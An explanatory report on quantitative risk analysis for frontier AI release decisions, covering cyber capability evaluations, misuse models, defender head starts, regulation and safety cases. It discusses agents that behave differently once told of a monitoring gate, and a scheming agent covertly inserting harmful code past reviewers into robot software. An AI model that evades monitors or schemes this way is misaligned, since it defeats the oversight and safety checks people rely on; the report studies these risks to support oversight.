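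The two models' measured skills were close at the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results didn't show whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

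Anterola and colleagues score Mythos Preview at 6 in 10 and GPT-5.5 at 2 in 10. The 6 came from a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), and it makes the gap look larger than the April scores do. With the April scores, their decision model puts the added harm from public access at $58.9 billion for Mythos Preview and $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5. This $3 billion difference is tiny compared with the tenfold range for baseline losses, so it can't explain why one company released its model and the other did not.

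R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably also shaped Anthropic's decision. A company that can't serve a model to everyone gains less from releasing it to everyone. In a decision network, this would lower the benefits of full release and could make restricted release the best option even if the probability of harm stayed the same. Outsiders who infer a company's risk estimate from its caution could therefore be misled.

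### Nine attack scenarios as Bayesian networks

Anterola and colleagues use single numbers, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use probability distributions throughout. They build a separate Bayesian network for each of nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Arcs run from the first node, a benchmark score, to the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage of an attack and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss.

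They run each network for a world without useful AI, for the best AI of late 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in the benchmarks. Each run produces a distribution for the average yearly loss. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raises the expected loss. As capability rises, the distributions become wider and flatter in nearly every scenario, because the estimators are less sure about the effects of systems nobody has seen.

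To find out which inputs cause this uncertainty, Murray and colleagues calculate how much the distribution of total loss changes when one factor becomes known. The four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) contribute about equally, so a developer who learned any one of them exactly, such as how likely attacks were to succeed, would still face most of the original uncertainty.

The choice of estimator makes a bigger difference than any of the four factors. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and a language model simulating five experts supplied the AI-related estimates for the rest. In the scenario with both, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. The language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its estimates of quantities were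 up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, underestimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage by half each makes the estimated loss one eighth of what it should be.

Two scenarios show how the width of a range can distort an expected value. For state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, the results suggest that the AI of late 2025 lowered the risk. The language model did expect some friction from using AI tools. But it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and Murray and colleagues think both effects contributed. For quantities, they use a distribution with the average

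(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the best guess for some quantity is 1, with a baseline range from 0.5 to 10. The average is 2.4. If the estimator lowers the upper end to 2 and changes nothing else, the average drops to 1.1. The expected loss falls by more than half, even though the best guess is still 1.

These networks contain no release decision. They model attackers as having full use of the AI system, and they leave out safeguards and any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, which would act much like *s* in the release case. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. A developer could still use the structure to break *q* into parts, as long as the estimates came from people.

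### Release timing as a game

Neither cyber model gives a developer any reason to release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, include one, because in their model defenders need the AI too. A developer can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, or withhold it from both sides for the whole 48 weeks of the game. The developer's payoff is

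the defenders' welfare − the cost of a week's delay × the number of weeks of delay.

After the developer chooses, an attacker and a defender race to exploit or fix the same security holes. The attacker has to find a hole and write a working exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender has to find the hole, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each side's weekly chance of completing a step depends on which AI model it has.

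Those weekly chances show why a head start helps. If a step succeeds with probability 0.25 each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for one security hole, with the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model and Mythos Preview as the newer one, gives these average times:

| Who has the newer model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
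| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the newer model to both sides speeds up both, but it widens the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

For this pair of models and two security holes, Landolt and colleagues find that the best policy is to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this raises the defenders' welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from one fully exposed exploit in one week. They set the loss from delay at 0.05 a week, which comes to 1.2 over 24 weeks and leaves a net gain of 2.28.

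They test this result with a sensitivity analysis that changes one rate at a time from many starting points. The speed of writing and testing patches affects the defenders' welfare most, and the speed of reverse-engineering patches affects it least. They also draw the rates at random from the estimates of five simulated experts, all played by one language model. For four successive pairs of AI models, a head start is best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

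Those percentages reflect uncertainty about the rates but not about the cost of delay, for which there is no public data. Landolt and colleagues set that cost at 0.05, a value from the range where a limited head start had come out best in a trial calculation. For Mythos Preview, they report that some head start is best at every cost they examined, but its length depends on the cost and on how many security holes the two sides are working on. It is 12 weeks for one hole and 24 for two, and the model can't handle more than three. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security holes in Firefox. The model therefore supports giving a head start, but not a specific number of weeks.

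Landolt and colleagues also assume that early access never leaks, but their result doesn't depend heavily on this. If attackers got the newer model on the first day, the delay would gain the developer nothing and still lose it 1.2. A 24-week head start therefore beats public release as long as the chance of such a leak is below about 65%. Anterola and colleagues, by contrast, calculate that exposure above 1.5% is too much. The two results are compatible because a leaky restriction can be much better than no restriction and still let through more harm than a fixed limit allows.

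Anthropic gave defenders a head start of about eight to twelve weeks, from April to June. It ended with a public release under extra safeguards, an option the game doesn't include.

### Approving a change from incomplete logs

Developers usually keep changing the safeguards around a model after releasing it, and each change needs approval. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study how much an organisation can learn about a change from its existing logs. Of the four models, theirs comes closest to using a credal set.

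In the main example, a monitor scores each action that an AI agent proposes, and a gate determines what happens to it. The existing gate lets every action through. The organisation is considering a gate that refuses high-scoring actions and lets the agent try something else. A logged episode shows how that episode would end under the new gate only if the gate would have refused nothing, because the log doesn't record what the agent would have tried after a refusal.

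An analyst can get a lower probability of harm by assuming that these unresolved episodes cause no harm from then on, and an upper probability by assuming that they all do. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to 7,200 logged episodes and two versions of the gate. They required a probability of harm of at most 0.25 and a task success rate of at least 0.37.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
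| After rerunning the unresolved episodes | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| In live use | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to settle either decision, because both ranges include 0.25. The missing input is the probability of harm after a refusal. Ignoring sampling error, gate 1 meets the limit only if this probability is below about 6%, while gate 2 meets it up to about 43%. The reruns gave estimates of roughly 35% for gate 1 and 16% for gate 2. Gate 2 was easier to approve, even though its range was more than three times as wide, because the probability at which its decision would change was far from the true value.

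An analyst who took the shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the episode would have used the bottom of each range and wrongly approved gate 1 at 0.244. Gate 1 turned out to be too harmful in live use.

Zhao and colleagues resolved the open episodes by saving the state of the agent's computer just before each high-scoring action and restarting from there. Given the log, this took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions. However, if restarted runs can differ too much from live ones, no number of them will settle the question. For gate 2, approval could be justified only if the probability of an outcome in a restarted run was within about 26 percentage points of its probability in a live run.

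The detail in a log can matter as much as its length. For a gate that simply stops the agent, when the log recorded the step at which harm occurred, Zhao and colleagues could guarantee at 95% confidence that the probability of harm was no higher than 0.064. When the log recorded only whether harm occurred, the bound rose to 0.159, because nobody could tell whether the gate would have stopped the agent in time. Collecting more episodes without recording the step would not resolve that uncertainty.

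The method is much less useful when the change is a new AI model. In one test, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the log did not narrow the range for the probability of harm, which stayed at 0 to 1. The method also fails if the agent knows about the change. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up more often than predicted from the old logs.

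### How the four models compare

| Model | Options | Benefits | Treatment of uncertainty | Input that decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues | Five levels of access | None | Single numbers, repeated for low and high baseline losses | Exposure factors, for trusted access |
| Murray and colleagues | None | None | Distributions, sampled one expert at a time | No single factor, but human and simulated experts differ widely |
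| Landolt and colleagues | Public release, a head start for defenders, or withholding | Less damage to defenders, and no cost of delay | Random draws for the rates, and a range of delay costs | Cost of delay and number of security holes, for the length of the head start |
| Zhao and colleagues | Approve or reject a change | A minimum rate of task success | Lower and upper bounds, narrowed by reruns | Probability of harm after a refusal |

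An analyst can't simply combine these models, because they measure harm in different units (dollars a year, weeks of exposure to an exploit, and harmful episodes). It is more practical to take one model and add what it lacks.

Adding benefits to the model by Anterola and colleagues changes which of its inputs matter. At the central baseline, public access causes $67.6 billion a year more harm than trusted access. A regulator should therefore prefer public access only if its benefits, including better defences, exceed those of trusted access by at least that much. The extra benefits needed are $13.5 billion if baseline losses are $100 billion, and $135 billion if they are $1 trillion. This tenfold range for baseline losses made no difference to the harm limit, but it could easily decide this comparison. The exposure factors for trusted access, which decided whether that option met the limit,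 now hardly matter. Tripling them all would reduce the extra benefits needed at the central baseline by less than 1%.

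## Reporting the analysis and checking someone else's

Outsiders can rerun the cyberattack model by Anterola and colleagues and see which inputs its verdict depends on, because they published their figures. A report on a release decision should make the same thing possible. It needs to give:

- the options, including any that the analyst considered and dropped;
- the graph, with a reason for each missing arc that someone might dispute;
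- the range for each input, its source, and the method that turned the evidence into a range;
- the benefits and losses, and who set them;
- the decision rule, who chose it and when;
- the switch points under that rule, and any smaller joint changes that would reverse the decision.

The last item is easy to get wrong. The earlier switch points, such as 0.063 for *p*, apply to a developer who maximizes expected utility at the best guesses. Minimax regret depends on the ends of the ranges, so a developer who uses it needs different switch points.

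### A specimen for the release case

In this specimen, the developer's board has chosen minimax regret.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Restricted release |
| Options | Full release, restricted release, hold. Staff use is the same under all three. Dropped: release to a much smaller group of partners |
| Harm counted | One incident within two years that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, beyond the risk under hold |
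| Graph | Arcs run from capability and option to harm, and from harm and option to value. No test comes before the decision, and the capability does not affect the benefits |
| *p*, dangerous capability | 0.02 to 0.20, best guess 0.08. Expert judgement |
| *q*, harm under full release, given the capability | 0.05 to 0.30, best guess 0.15. Lowest and highest ends of three experts' 90% ranges |
| *s*, exposure factor | 0.05 to 0.40, best guess 0.15. Testers got in 3 times out of 20; exact 95% interval, with both ends raised because real attackers have more time |
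| Values | Benefits of 100, 60 and 0; loss of 5,000 from serious harm. The board set all four |
| Formulas | Full: 100 − 5,000*pq*. Restricted: 60 − 5,000*pqs*. Hold: 0 |
| Rule | Minimax regret. The board chose it before the analyst ran the network |
| Largest regret | Full 245, restricted 60, hold 95 |
| Other rules | Gamma-maximin picks hold, Gamma-maximax picks full release, and expected utility at the best guesses picks restricted release |

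The second half of the page lists what would reverse the recommendation if everything else stayed the same.

| Judgement | Value used | Hold wins if it is | Full release wins if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range for *p* | 0.20 | above 0.26 | below 0.054 |
| Top of the range for *q* | 0.30 | above 0.39 | below 0.081 |
| Top of the range for *s* | 0.40 | above 0.52 | never |
| Loss from serious harm | 5,000 | above 6,400 | below 1,390 |
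| Benefits of full release | 100 | below 65 | above 204 |
| Benefits of restricted release | 60 | below 25 | never |

The page ends with two more results. Hold also ranks first if the upper bounds of all three probability ranges rise by about 9%, and it leads by 0.25 if full release is removed from the options.

### How an analysis can be steered

A developer can get the answer it wants without making any arithmetic mistakes, for example by setting the ranges after seeing the results. Suppose the testers had got in 6 times out of 20. The exact 95% interval for *s* would reach 0.54, and the minimax regret choice would be hold. The imprecise beta range, with *k* = 2, would reach only 0.36, and the choice would be restricted release. Both methods are respectable, so a checker can't object to either on its own. The checker should ask which method the developer had committed to before the test.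 If the developer hadn't committed to one, the checker should run both and report that the answer depends on the method.

The choice of decision rule gives the developer even more discretion, so the specimen lists the result under each of the other rules. A checker can also look at which rule the developer used for previous releases. A company that has switched from minimax regret to Gamma-maximax since its last release should have to explain why.

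A convenient loss figure is harder to spot because few people have a sense of how large a loss of 5,000 units is. The checker can translate it into a probability. With benefits of 100, a loss of 5,000 means the board would choose full release over hold if the chance of a serious incident was below 2%, or 1 in 50. A board member who would accept no more than a 1 in 70 chance is using a loss of 7,000, which changes the specimen's recommendation to hold. People who gain nothing from the release should also say what chance they would accept.

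The specimen also shows that leaving out an option can change the recommendation. With the benefits of 55 and the exposure factor of 0.02 assumed earlier, the dropped option has a largest regret of 40 and a lowest expected utility of 49, so it would be the best option under both minimax regret and Gamma-maximin. The checker should ask people outside the company to add options before the analysis starts.

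Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder accepts them, and they allow mixtures of the listed options. If no mixture satisfies everyone, they recommend changing the list instead of continuing to search for a compromise. In the release case, suppose that, using the best-guess estimates, the board insists on benefits of at least 45 and a reviewer insists on a probability of harm of at most 0.0015. None of the three options meets both demands. A new option, admitting four fifths of the partners, would meet both, with benefits of 48 and a probability of harm of 0.00144, if both figures shrink in proportion to the number of partners.

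All these checks are easier if the developer settles the specification before anyone reads the test results. It can give an auditor a dated copy of the options, graph, values and decision rule, along with the number of trials and the method for turning results into ranges. The analyst may still need to change the specification later, because a test can reveal a route to harm that nobody had considered. If so, the report should give the answer under both versions. The auditor also needs the test logs to check that the developer hadn't seen the results before settling the specification.

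### What the rules of 2026 require

The European Union, California and New York all require some account of how a developer handles risk, but none requires a report as full as the specimen. The EU's code of practice comes closest. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

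The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give a range (the code's example is "X-Y%") or a word such as "moderate".

Before a release, signatories must normally send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk and describes how they made the decision. The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is close to a list of switch points. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so a checker isn't limited to favorable examples.

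The code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests failed to bring out everything the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. The code has a larger gap for a decision analyst because signatories have to show that the risk is acceptable but don't have to compare options or estimate benefits. A company could comply fully without showing that full release was better than restricted release.

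Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes four duties that the law places on certain developers. They must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. None of these duties requires them to state a probability or a range.

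New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the result closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, from the New York State Senate, requires large developers to explain how they set capability thresholds and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must publish summaries of those assessments by release. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above certain sizes, but it does not quantify "foreseeable" or "material" or require developers to give probabilities.

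Under the law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that wrote its decision rule into the framework would risk a penalty if it ignored the rule to get a more favorable answer. It could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

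Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement does not by itself oblige developers to state a probability, and an annual audit may come too late to stop a particular release. But an auditor could compare each analysis with the specification written before it.

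### Safety cases with a numerical claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through one for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million.

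They assign half of this limit, 1 in 20,000, to harm involving human malice and the other half to harm without malice. They then split the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims of its own, so each gets 1 in 40,000. The shares add up to the total as long as every route to harm belongs to exactly one branch, even if the branches aren't independent.

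A decision network with ranges can test whether a branch stays within its share. Take harmful code that a scheming agent writes into the robots' software, with these invented ranges:

- the agent attempts it during the three months, 0.001 to 0.05;
- reviewers miss the code, 0.02 to 0.10;
- the robots' physical limits then fail to prevent harm, 0.01 to 0.05.

The product lies between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 4,000. The upper end is ten times the share for scheming, so the claim fails. The network also shows how much evidence the claim would need. With the other two inputs at their highest, the claim holds only if reviewers miss at most 1% of harmful changes. To show this with the three-over-*n* bound, RobotCorp would have to plant about 300 harmful changes and have its reviewers catch every one. If it couldn't rely on the physical limits at all, it would have to plant about 6,000.

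Adding up the shares is a simple way to check the total, and it reveals a fault here. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or the agent's direct actions on company systems. The claim for the robots' code uses the whole 1 in 40,000, and the claim for direct actions has no number. If direct actions also had a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing harm, the total would be 1 in 8,000, which is over the limit. Barrett and colleagues present the case as unfinished and intended for a decision about further funding, not deployment. They also list deriving the 1 in 10,000 target as an open problem.

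Even a finished case of this kind would show only that the risk is below a ceiling. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not weighed the cost of the controls against the productivity the agent would bring, so RobotCorp couldn't use the case to choose between options.

A developer can also change the shares after a disappointing test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of verified safety cases in which overseers could trace changes between versions. A checker could use it to see whether a developer had given a failing branch a larger share.

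### The objection of false precision

A figure of 1 in 40,000 for how often an agent schemes is only a target, though it can look like a measurement, because nobody has watched tens of thousands of deployments to measure the rate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", and that a safety case can create a false sense of safety because it can't rule out unknown risks. A board may also see the number without the list of open problems that came with it.

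A verdict in words depends on the same judgements as a numerical analysis, but makes them harder to find. With the release case's values, anyone who prefers full release to hold is treating the probability of serious harm as below 2%, whether or not they write that down. Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose harm requires three steps and an expert calls each one "unlikely". A reader who takes that to mean 5% gets about 1 in 8,000 for all three, while a reader who takes it to mean 30% gets about 1 in 37. Anthropic and METR could both call a risk "low" while disagreeing about why.

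This is a good reason to keep the numbers, but not to use a number without evidence. Ranges show uncertainty better than single figures, although their ends can be falsely precise too. In the specimen, hold overtakes restricted release if the tops of all three ranges rise by about 9%, which would move the top for *s* from 0.40 to 0.44. No panel of experts can distinguish between those two figures. Under minimax regret, the board can therefore be fairly confident in rejecting full release, but it should treat the choice between restricted release and hold as close.
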